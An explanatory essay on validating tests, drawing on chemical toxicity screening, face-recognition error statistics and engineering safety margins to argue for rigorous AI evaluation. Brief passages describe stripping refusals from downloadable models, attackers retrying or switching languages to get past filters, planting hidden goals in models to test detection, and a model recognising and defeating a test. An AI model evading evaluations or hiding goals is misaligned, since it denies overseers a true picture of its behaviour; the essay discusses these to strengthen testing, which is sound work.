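Suppose regulators screen 1,000 chemicals, of which 50 cause cancer. Their test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the chemicals that cause cancer. Its specificity is also 80%, meaning it clears 80% of those that don't.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

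Only 40 of the 230 flagged chemicals, about 17%, are harmful. Of the 770 that the test clears, 760, or about 99%, are harmless, but 95% of all the chemicals were harmless to begin with. A clear result lowers the chance that a chemical is harmful only from 5% to 1.3%.

In general, the probability that a flagged item is harmful is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. If 60% of the chemicals caused cancer, as in the rat and mouse data above, about 86% of the chemicals the same test flagged would cause cancer, and about 73% of those it cleared would not. Organisers of validation studies deliberately include many harmful chemicals, so regulators can't expect the same share of flagged chemicals to be harmful in everyday use.

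Running a second, independent test of the same quality on the 230 flagged chemicals would leave 32 harmful and 38 harmless ones flagged, so nearly half of the remainder would be harmful. But it would wrongly clear eight more harmful chemicals, raising the number missed from 10 to 18.

Running several tests on everything and acting on any positive result has the opposite effect. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* summarises an evaluation by Kirkland and colleagues of a set of three laboratory tests for genetic damage. The set caught 93% of rodent carcinogens, but about 80% of the 177 chemicals that did not cause cancer also tested positive in at least one test. If 5% of chemicals were carcinogens, a positive result from this set would raise the probability that a chemical was a carcinogen from 5% to just under 6%.

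The same arithmetic applies when AI developers run long lists of tests for dangerous abilities. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. For a danger such as a pandemic, a regulator might accept that many false alarms, as long as an alarm leads to a closer look and not an automatic ban. Missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than delaying a harmless one by a month.

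### What nanomaterials did to validated tests

Tests that laboratories had trusted for decades turned out to have limits when used on nanomaterials, which contain particles much smaller than a bacterium. The Ames test suits chemicals that dissolve and seep into the bacteria. Many nanoparticles can't get through the bacterial wall, and bacteria don't swallow particles as many animal cells do. A plate with no extra colonies could mean that the particles are harmless or that they never reached the DNA. In the second case, the test would still look reliable because every laboratory would get the same uninformative negative result.

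Other methods failed in other ways. Carbon nanotubes bound to the dye in a common test of cell survival and made living cells look dead. Particles may also clump together or sink, and then the laboratory doesn't know what dose its cells received.

The OECD's working party on nanomaterials, set up in 2006, concluded that the existing approach to testing was broadly sound but that some methods needed adapting, especially for preparing samples and measuring doses. OECD experts advised against using the Ames test, which relies on bacteria, on nanomaterials, and EU law now lets companies test mammalian cells instead where bacteria are unsuitable. The OECD revised its guidelines for inhalation tests in 2018, after twelve years in which sunscreens containing nanoparticles were already on sale.

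AI products change by a comparable amount every year or two. A test validated on chatbots that answer one question at a time may not work for an agent that can search the web, run programs and try again. If the agent can't operate the test's software, it will score zero no matter who runs the test.

### The same steps for an AI evaluation

Suppose a government wants to use a set of virology questions to find models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Validating the question set in the OECD's way might involve the following.

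| Step | For the virology questions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide which models need a slower test with human volunteers, not which models are safe |
| Protocol | Fix the wording, tools, time allowed, number of attempts, grader and pass mark |
| Repeatability | One institute runs the questions several times on the same model |
| Trial across laboratories | Four institutes set up the test separately and run it on the same coded models |
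| Relevance | Check whether models with higher scores give volunteers more help in a laboratory |
| Limits | List the types of model, languages and tools that the trial covered |
| Adoption | A public body approves the test for this purpose |

Some of these steps would need to change for AI. Chemists publish their protocols in full, but if AI testers published all their questions, models might learn the answers in training. Testers could publish the method with a few sample questions and share the rest only with approved laboratories. It is also harder to hide a model's identity behind a code than a chemical's, because the model's answers may reveal who made it.

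*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) says that evaluations of general-purpose AI should have four qualities. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a quirk of the test, and reproducibility means that others can obtain the same result. Both belong to what the OECD calls reliability. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, which is close to what the OECD calls relevance. Portability means that other organisations can run the test on their own machines without rebuilding it.

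Research found that existing evaluations fell short. Changing the wording of a question or the test format changed scores substantially. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scores varied across ten runs even when the wording stayed the same. Better prompts, added tools and further training also changed scores, and testers had no agreed protocol for using them.

These findings concern models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. But newer tests have more parts that can vary. An agent's score can depend on its tools, time limit and number of attempts. If a task has no single right answer, the score also depends on the grader, which may be another AI model. Under the OECD's approach, the protocol should specify all of these. A developer that changes the grader has changed the test, and should check that the new scores are comparable with the old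 ones before announcing an improvement.

A test can give repeatable scores but measure the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested how often its Llama 3 model agreed to requests for harmful content. Anyone can download that model and cheaply train it to stop refusing, so the result is a poor guide to what a criminal could get from it.

Governments have begun joint trials. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method can affect the results, as a chemist would expect after a first small trial. The exercise helped to find problems, but it did not produce a measure of agreement like the 87% for the test on hens' eggs.

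The network behind that exercise, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the EU. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the members agreed on around a meeting in San Diego in 2025. The members agreed that testers should first decide what they want to find out and whether to measure a model's best performance or its usual one. Testers should also check for faults (for example by reading transcripts), report their uncertainty, consider other languages and cultures, and document their methods so that others can repeat them.

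These rules are sensible but give no figures for how much disagreement is acceptable. The participants left open how to test whole systems and how much to publish about dangerous abilities. They also did not settle whether a test needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. The OECD requires the equivalent for every chemical test. Some participants pointed out that many AI evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. That is a fair reason to leave a risk model out of a research benchmark, but a test that decides whether a company may release a model should have one.

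Even if all ten members got identical scores, the scores might not match what happens when people use the model. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, address this problem in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They draw three lessons from older industries: evaluations should measure what matters in real use, the measures should be continually refined, and the institutions that do the work should be funded. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with it.

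They recommend comparing tests before release with monitoring afterwards. For example, a benchmark might show that a model writes working code, while monitoring shows that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. Testers could then add a test of whether people can follow the code. Similarly, American health authorities learned from reports after vaccination that Covid-19 vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, and they changed the dosage advice for boys and young men, who were most affected.

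Weidinger and colleagues accept that generative AI is harder to measure than most products because it has no fixed use, can answer the same question differently each time, and may form relationships with users that change over months. It also costs more to test than earlier AI did. In 2022, running HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of processor time, even though two companies let the testers use their models for free.

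### Harms that have not happened yet

Monitoring can correct a test only if the harm happens often enough for people to learn from it. In the 1970s toxicologists knew of fewer than two dozen human carcinogens, but they could also check the Ames test against hundreds of chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. There is no comparable list of AI models that did and did not cause a pandemic, and compiling one would require pandemics to happen. This lack of known cases is the main obstacle to validating tests for catastrophic harm.

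Chemical regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. When no good reference data exist for the harm a test concerns, the OECD allows the test's developers to assess its relevance from whatever information is available. It recommends reviewing the test's status periodically afterwards. The test's reliability must still be established in the normal way.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety claims. Developers often argue that a model that fails an easier version of a dangerous task could not do the real thing. This is sound only if the testers have thought of every serious threat, the dangerous act requires the skill they tested, and they have brought out the model's full ability. For example, a model that fails to plan a laboratory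 procedure from start to finish might still help a criminal who already has one from a journal and only needs to find out why it went wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for existing models if the danger is misuse, partly because experts can study what criminals would try. They see no way at present to justify them for models that act on their own and might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered. Predictions about future models also assume, for instance, that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and far enough ahead for testers to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet rigorously justify either assumption. They propose that outside experts review the justifications and that development be required to stop if these are inadequate.

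Applied strictly, this would probably halt much of today's work on advanced AI. Chemical regulators have never required so much, since they rely on rat tests without proof that the results predict cancer in people. But they can withdraw a solvent approved by mistake, and the damage is limited. The case for stopping therefore depends on how bad and how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is, which no validation study can settle. The case for disclosure is much easier to accept. A regulator could refuse to count a test as evidence of safety unless the developer states the test's assumptions, and still encourage developers to use unvalidated tests to look for problems. Barnett and Thiergart also favour running such tests.

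Researchers can also measure something closer to the missing outcomes by running a human uplift trial. They randomly divide volunteers into a group with an AI model and a group with only the internet, then see which group gets further with a safe version of a dangerous task, such as growing a harmless virus. The OECD places more confidence in a test the more closely it measures the harm itself, and by that standard an uplift trial is much better than a set of questions.

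Such trials are slow, expensive and imperfect, but testers could check quicker methods against them, as the Ames test was checked against tests on rats and mice. If models with higher scores on the virology questions also gave volunteers more help, the questions would become a credible screen. Showing this would take trials of many models, however, and results go out of date quickly, as RAND's did. The volunteers may also be less persistent than terrorists, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

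Cyberattacks offer much better evidence because they happen every day. Testers can compare a model's score on practice exercises with its success in attacking a replica of a hospital's network, and then with the attacks criminals carry out.

The best available way to check a test method for models that might resist human control is probably to plant a fault. One team trains a model to hide an ability or pursue a secret goal, and a second team, which doesn't know what the first has done, tries to find the fault. A method that misses planted faults is clearly not good enough, but one that finds them may still miss faults that arise by themselves, much as the Ames test misses carcinogens that don't cause mutations. A model that recognises the test could also defeat it.

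### Who would approve AI tests

Toxicologists once had nearly 200 tests for genetic damage to choose from. In an American programme, 196 scientists reviewed the published research on 23 of them, and the field then settled on a small group of tests for routine use. AI has many benchmarks, but nobody is responsible for narrowing them down.

Paskov and colleagues propose that the EU set up a taskforce of independent researchers to write standards for evaluations and keep them up to date. The taskforce could sit within the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, whose duties already include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models. Alternatively, it could sit within the Act's advisory forum, where CEN's permanent seat would give it a link to conventional standards. The panel seems more suitable, because choosing a sound test method is a scientific job and the forum exists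 to represent interested groups.

The taskforce would need results from joint trials, whichever organisation hosted it. Without them, it could only collect expert opinions. It would also have to work faster than the OECD, which took seven years to write its guidance on validation, because at that speed it would approve tests for models that people had stopped using. It could approve each test for a stated purpose and class of models, and let the approval lapse after a year unless someone showed that the test still worked on the latest models.

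## Running enough trials to know an error rate

Even a sound test can mislead if testers run it too few times. A model that complies with one dangerous request in ten still has a 35% chance of refusing ten in a row. People who test biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other features, have had to deal with this problem because a useful passport gate makes mistakes too rarely for a small test to catch any.

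### Two kinds of error

A passport gate photographs a traveller, compares the face with the passport photo and calculates a similarity score. It opens if the score reaches a threshold. A false match lets in someone carrying another person's passport, and a false non-match turns away the passport's real owner. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between different people that the system calls a match, and the false non-match rate as the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it calls a non-match.

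Raising the threshold reduces false matches but turns away more genuine travellers. These invented figures show the pattern for one system.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |

A detection error trade-off curve plots the two rates against each other at every threshold. Testers usually draw it on logarithmic scales, because the rates can range from one in a hundred to one in a million. A system whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on which error is more serious.

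Neither rate means much alone, since a gate that never opened would have no false matches. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to report both rates at the same threshold. It discourages single-number summaries such as the equal error rate, which is the value where the two rates are equal. It accepts an overall score only if the score reflects practical matters such as the consequences of each kind of error.

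A filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model can make the same two mistakes. Its developer can make it strict enough to stop almost every dangerous request, but it will then also refuse more nurses who ask about overdoses. A claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many harmless requests it refuses at the same setting.

Biometric testers can run an algorithm on stored images, try a whole system on volunteers in a mock-up, or watch it at work in a real airport. Stored images give repeatable results but leave out the traveller who looks away from the camera. A real airport includes that traveller, but nobody there knows for certain who was an impostor. AI testers have a similar choice between a benchmark, a simulated hospital ward and a real one. (People who deliberately try to fool the system, for instance with a fake fingerprint, need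 separate tests.)

### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST has a long-running programme, once called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, that tests algorithms on stored images. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the agency has renamed the programme and split it in two. One part covers recognising people, and the other covers analysing images, for example to estimate someone's age.

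Developers send NIST their algorithms as compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. NIST then runs the software on photos that developers never see, such as police mugshots and border-crossing photos. Entry is free and open to developers from any country, who may submit new algorithms every three months. NIST keeps publishing new results under the developers' names. Neurotechnology, one of the companies tested, counted 451 developers in the one-to-one results in October 2026.

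*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), makes clear that the programme does not certify anything. NIST measures performance and leaves buyers to decide what is good enough. Companies still advertise their results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August when it announced "top performance" in NIST's test of database searches. This publicity gives companies a reason to enter a voluntary test, though they can choose to announce only the categories in which they did well.

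Face recognition error rates are now very low. In March 2026 an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th in its best category, yet it failed to recognise the right person 1.08% of the time at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For database searches, ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, when set so that one in 1,000 searches for someone not in the database returned a false match. The leading algorithms have probably improved since.

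Grother says that a face search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, and the photos are fairly recent, unaltered and of reasonable quality. Most of the remaining errors involve very poor photos, children, injuries or long gaps between photos. One 2024 algorithm, for example, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the database photo had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Old software is another risk. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match a pair of photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

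### Why searches produce more false matches

A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, but a search compares one face with everyone in a database. If the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is roughly *Nf* when *Nf* is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. The false match rate is one in a million, so each innocent visitor has about a one in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets about five false alarms. If one real cheat also turns up each day and the system catches them, five alarms in six are false. The American drugstore chain Rite Aid had this problem on a larger scale. Its system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which in 2023 banned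 the company from using face recognition for five years.

Operators can raise the threshold as the database grows, but the system will miss more of the people they are looking for. The formula does not fit every product. Some search algorithms keep their false positive rate roughly constant regardless of database size, so testers have to measure searches directly.

### Differences between groups of people

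An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A 2019 NIST study tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people (*NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*). False match rates were higher for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the old and the very young. Price (2019) reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that false positives were more common for African American women in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. False positives matter more in a police search than at a passport gate, because they can lead to false accusations.

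The differences varied greatly between algorithms. NIST (2019) found that the search algorithms with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate, so fairness did not require giving up accuracy.

The technology has since become much more accurate, but Grother reports that most algorithms submitted since 2019 still have different false match rates for different groups. With one algorithm, two different men aged 20 to 35 had about one chance in 24,000 of a false match if both were born in Poland, and one in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. In a search test, Grother set each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women returned a false positive. At that setting, one algorithm wrongly returned another East Asian woman in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women. These examples are not typical of every product.

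The bigger change is that buyers can find out more. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that gives each one-to-one algorithm's false match rate for its best and worst groups, out of 50 combinations of region, age and sex. It also explains why missed matches and false matches need different remedies. Missed matches often come from bad photography, such as poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person, so a better camera would help. It would not help with false matches, which occur even in excellent photos. One cause of those is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few people from the group.

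Police searches add another source of error, the person who checks the results. Police often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong and only the human check can prevent a mistake. Comparing photos of strangers is difficult, and modern algorithms do it better than most people. The human check failed in the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, and police wrongly arrested both men.

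AI safeguards could have similar gaps, for instance if a filter works well in English and badly in Swahili. A developer that reports one average rate for all languages would hide the gap, and a criminal could switch to Swahili.

### The rules of three and 30

Suppose a test produces no errors. The true error rate may be zero, or it may be so low that the testers were lucky. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find an upper bound on *p*, statisticians usually look for the value that would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

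(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *Np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. That bound is 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20.

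The bound applies to each group separately, so 3,000 error-free trials spread evenly over 50 languages give only 60 trials per language and a bound of 5% for each.

Running only the minimum number of trials is also risky for the developer. A model with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 is at half the 0.1% bound, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer that wants to demonstrate a rate below 0.1% should plan for a longer test that allows a few failures.

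Under the rule of 30, a test that produces at least 30 errors lets testers be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials give a measured rate of 1% and a likely range of 0.7% to 1.3%. The margin is 30% because a count of 30 typically varies by about √30, or 5.5, which is 18% of 30, and a 90% interval extends about 1.64 times that far in each direction.

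Estimating an error rate more precisely takes many more trials. ISO/IEC requires 260 errors for a margin of 10%, but only 11 for a margin of 50%. If an AI model fails once in 1,000 attempts, observing 30 errors would take about 30,000 trials.

### When trials are not independent

Both rules assume that trials are independent, which is seldom true in biometrics. Researchers call people whom a system often fails to recognise "goats", people who are easy to impersonate "lambs", and people who often match others "wolves". A goat who tries the gate ten times may fail every time, but those failures are mostly evidence about one person. Ten attempts by each of 100 people therefore give less information about the error rate than one attempt by each of 1,000.

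Testers can rarely recruit enough people to make every comparison independent. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that is supposed to have a false non-match rate of 1% and a false match rate of 0.1%. Under the rule of 30, testing it takes 3,000 comparisons between samples from the same person and 30,000 between samples from different people. If each volunteer could be used in only one of those 30,000 comparisons, the test would need 60,000 volunteers. In practice, testers reuse a smaller group and accept more uncertainty.

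In AI tests, prompts take the place of people. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 3,000 trials, but these consist of 100 prompts with 30 variants each, such as different wordings of the same request for a poison recipe. If the model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if the variants behave independently and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* variants per prompt, the effective number of trials is roughly

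*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 trials then give about as much information as 194 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 1.5%, roughly fifteen times the 0.1% the developer might claim.

| Correlation within a prompt | Effective trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
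| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

This calculation is approximate, and the correlation is hard to know because a test with no failures provides no information about whether failures cluster. The developer could estimate the correlation from a similar test that produced failures, perhaps on an older model. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to count only the prompts, which gives a bound of 3%.

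Variants are still useful. Extra attempts by a volunteer already in the laboratory cost very little, and for the same money they often give a more precise result than recruiting a few more people. Thirty wordings of a prompt are also cheap to test, and one of them may expose a weakness that the original missed. But developers should report the number of distinct prompts alongside the number of trials. Similarly, in the test of the hospital assistant, 60 nurses would face 300 planted errors between them, but a careless nurse might miss all five of hers, so the result depends more on the number of nurses than on the number of errors.

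A larger test does not fix a poor choice of prompts. ISO/IEC says test volunteers should resemble the people who will use the system, and forbids testers to use anyone whose data helped develop it. It also warns that, beyond a certain sample size, poor selection causes more error than the limited number of volunteers. Poor selection is probably the bigger problem for AI, because nobody has a list of all the requests people will make. A bound of 0.1% from 3,000 varied prompts applies only to similar requests, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds.

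### Users who keep trying

A failure rate of 0.1% means that a single attempt to make the system fail has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.001, that chance is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Someone with a simple program could make 5,000 attempts in an afternoon.

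Keeping the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds to about 1% would require a failure rate of one in 100,000. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

Correlation helps the defender here, although it weakened the developer's evidence in the previous example. If the model always refuses a certain request, repeating it 1,000 times doesn't help an attacker. But attackers can change their approach after each refusal, so their chances may rise as they learn. Biometric testers have similarly noticed that people using an unfamiliar device are more likely to fail on their first attempt than on later ones.

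For this reason, ISO/IEC tells testers to measure the result of several attempts directly, using the number of attempts the real system allows, rather than calculate it from single attempts, which can give badly wrong answers. AI testers could likewise give skilled attackers a fixed number of attempts and report how many of them succeed within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. That would also show how much a developer gains by suspending accounts after repeated dangerous requests. Suspension doesn't help with a model that people can download, or against an attacker who opens new accounts.

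### Choosing the denominator

The choice of denominator for an error rate can change which product looks best. Suppose a testing firm asks an AI model factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate" of 60%. If the denominator is only the questions that the model could not answer correctly, the figure means that it guessed on 60% of those instead of admitting that it didn't know, not that 60% of all its answers were false.

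Two hypothetical models show how much this choice matters. Out of 100 questions, model A answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines to answer 8. Model B answers 30 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 63.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 12% | 7% |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 13% | 19% |

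Model B looks six times better by the first measure, but its answers are more likely to be wrong than model A's. The first measure shows whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the answer, and the third shows how far a user can trust the answers it gives. A company that wants to look good will pick the measure that favors it, so a standard for such tests should require reports to include the counts readers need to calculate all three.

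In biometrics, the equivalent is a photo too blurred to use. The false non-match rate leaves out such photos, so a system can improve its rate by rejecting every difficult photo before comparing it, even though the traveller still doesn't get through the gate. ISO/IEC therefore has a separate false reject rate, which counts unusable photos as rejections. If 5% of photos are unusable and the system wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, the false reject rate is 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or just under 6%. An AI test that leaves out every conversation in which the model crashed or ran out of time has the same flaw as the false non-match rate.

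### Whether face recognition is a fair comparison

Face recognition is unusually easy to score, because two photos either show the same person or they don't, and official records usually show which. Experts often disagree about whether an AI model's answer is persuasive or would really help a poisoner, so a precise error rate for such answers could give a false impression of certainty. The American government also had millions of labelled photos from police and border agencies, and it has no comparable advantage in judging text.

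But computers can score some AI tasks as definitively as a face match. A program can check whether an AI agent took control of a practice server, whether its code runs correctly, whether its mathematical proof is valid, or whether it deleted a file the user told it to keep. For tasks like these, developers could already report error rates with the same bounds and trade-off curves used in biometrics. Governments also have special knowledge of some dangerous subjects, such as nuclear weapons, though not of text in general.

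Face recognition tests are also less objective than they seem. In a test with 12 million mugshots, Grother attributes some apparent false matches to records that list one person under two names. According to ISO/IEC, mistakes in collecting test data can easily outnumber the system's own errors. Biometric testers therefore check the data and set rules in advance for which images to exclude.

When grading AI answers requires judgement, testers can measure the grader's errors as well as the model's. Suppose 10 answers out of 10,000 are truly harmful, a rate of 0.1%. The grader catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, or about 100. The measured rate is then 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and almost all of it comes from the grader's false alarms. Experts could review the 109 flagged answers in a day or two and remove most of these false alarms. They would also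 need to read a sample of the answers the grader passed to learn what it misses. This review would show how much of the error rate depends on real disagreements about what counts as harmful, though it would not settle them.

AI testers may find NIST's secrecy harder to copy than its statistics. NIST can keep its test photos secret because developers give it their software to run. The developer of an advanced AI model has good reason to fear theft and may refuse to let a copy leave its own computers. Testers would then have to send their questions to the developer, which could train its next model on them. A compromise would be to run the tests on secure computers that neither side fully controls, which would keep the questions hidden from the developer and prevent the testers from copying the model.

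## Setting the pass mark and the safety margin

Even when testers can measure a product's error rate precisely, somebody has to choose the pass mark that counts as good enough. Because no test reproduces real use exactly, most industries also leave a safety margin between the tested value and the value they think is dangerous. Structural engineers and toxicologists both calculate this margin with routine arithmetic.

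### How strong concrete has to be

Concrete varies from batch to batch, and about half of it would be weaker than the average, so engineers design for the characteristic strength instead, the value that no more than 5% of test results should fall below. For class C25/30, this is 25 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²) if the laboratory crushes cylinders and 30 if it crushes cubes, which withstand more because of their shape. One N/mm² is about the pressure of a 10-kilogram weight resting on a square centimetre.

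If results follow a bell curve, 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. (The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the results scatter.) The requirement for C25/30 then becomes

average − 1.645σ ≥ 25

A plant with a σ of 4 N/mm² therefore needs a true average of 31.6.

A new plant has too few results to estimate how much its concrete varies in strength, so the European standard sets a fixed margin. Under CEN's *EN 206-2:2026* (2026), "initial production" lasts until the plant has at least 35 results. During that time, the average of three consecutive results must be at least 4 N/mm² above the characteristic strength, which means at least 29 N/mm² for C25/30 concrete. A second rule stops two strong results from masking a very weak one. The British Standards Institution's (BSI's) copy of an earlier edition, *EN 206-1:2000* (2000), set the minimum for any single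 result at 4 N/mm² below the characteristic strength, or 21 N/mm² for the same concrete. Results of 36, 33 and 20 would meet the requirement for the average, at 29.7, but fail because of the 20. The current edition, BSI's *BS EN 206-1:2026* (2026), keeps a separate criterion for individual results.

Three results are not many. The table shows how often plants of different quality would pass the rule on averages, if σ is 4.

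| Results below 25 N/mm² | True average | Chance of passing with three results |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.6 | 87% |
| 10% | 30.1 | 69% |
| 20% | 28.4 | 39% |

One group of three is thus a lenient test, but the plant has to pass repeatedly. A plant with twice the allowed share of results below 25 has only about a 2% chance of passing ten separate groups in a row. A plant that exactly meets the 5% requirement would pass all ten a quarter of the time, so a sensible manager aims higher. Designers assume an average of 33 for this class, according to a table from the engineering website CalcForge.

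Once a plant has 35 results within a year, it can base its margin on its own standard deviation, σ. Its average over at least 15 results must then be at least 25 + 1.48σ. A steady plant with a σ of 2.5 needs an average of 28.7, while an erratic one with a σ of 6 needs 33.9 and will probably spend more on cement. The multiplier is lower than 1.645 because CEN's 5% limit applies to the weak concrete that gets through, calculated as the share of results below the mark multiplied by the plant's chance of passing. A plant with 10% of its results below the mark would pass about 22% of the time, which gives 2.2%, well under the limit.

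Engineers then add another margin, because concrete in a building may be weaker than the test cylinders, for example if the builders compacted it badly or let it dry too fast, and because design formulas are approximate. They divide the characteristic strength by a partial factor, normally 1.5 for concrete, which gives C25/30 a design strength of 25/1.5 = 16.7 N/mm². They also increase the loads they design for, typically by 35% for the building's own weight and 50% for people and furniture, so the strength and load margins multiply to about two.

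The second generation of the Eurocodes, Europe's rules for structural design, keeps partial factors as the default method, according to *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The JRC also lists a new brittleness factor and a reference age for concrete strength. For C25/30 concrete, both corrections can equal 1, which leaves the design strength at 16.7 MPa. In Britain, the first generation continues to apply until 30 March 2028 unless an authority specifies otherwise, according to BSI.

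The size of a partial factor depends on scatter, as *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) explains. In a simplified version, *V* is the standard deviation divided by the average. The characteristic strength is then the average times (1 − 1.645*V*). With the Eurocodes' usual reliability target, the design strength is the average times (1 − 3.04*V*), a value that the material would fall below about once in 850 cases. The partial factor is the ratio of the two:

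(1 − 1.645*V*) / (1 − 3.04*V*)

The safety factor is 1.20 when the coefficient of variation, *V*, is 10%, 1.38 when it is 15% and 1.71 when it is 20%. Better quality control reduces scatter and so justifies a smaller margin, which means its value can be calculated. The standard factor of 1.5 is a round figure that also allows for bad workmanship and imperfect formulas.

### Why toxicologists divide by a hundred

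Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose at which they observe no harm. Suppose that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others:

50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg/kg a day

An adult who weighs 60 kilograms could then take in 30 milligrams a day. Toxicologists call the two tens uncertainty factors.

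The hundredfold safety margin for chemicals began as a convention. It multiplies a factor of ten for differences between animals and people by another ten for differences among people. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration defended it for food additives as a good target, though not an absolute yardstick. Later research gave it some biological support. Small animals usually clear a chemical from their bodies faster, so a rat can often tolerate more for its weight than a person can. Toxicologists now commonly split the first ten into 4 for differences in how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for differences in how sensitive its tissues are, and they can replace either number if they have measurements for a particular chemical. EU guidance normally uses 5 instead of 10 for variation among workers, since a workforce contains no infants and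 few very ill people.

Critics reply that these are still default numbers, too large for some chemicals and too small for others. The method also treats chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to mixtures. And it doesn't suit chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, because regulators generally assume that even a small dose carries some risk.

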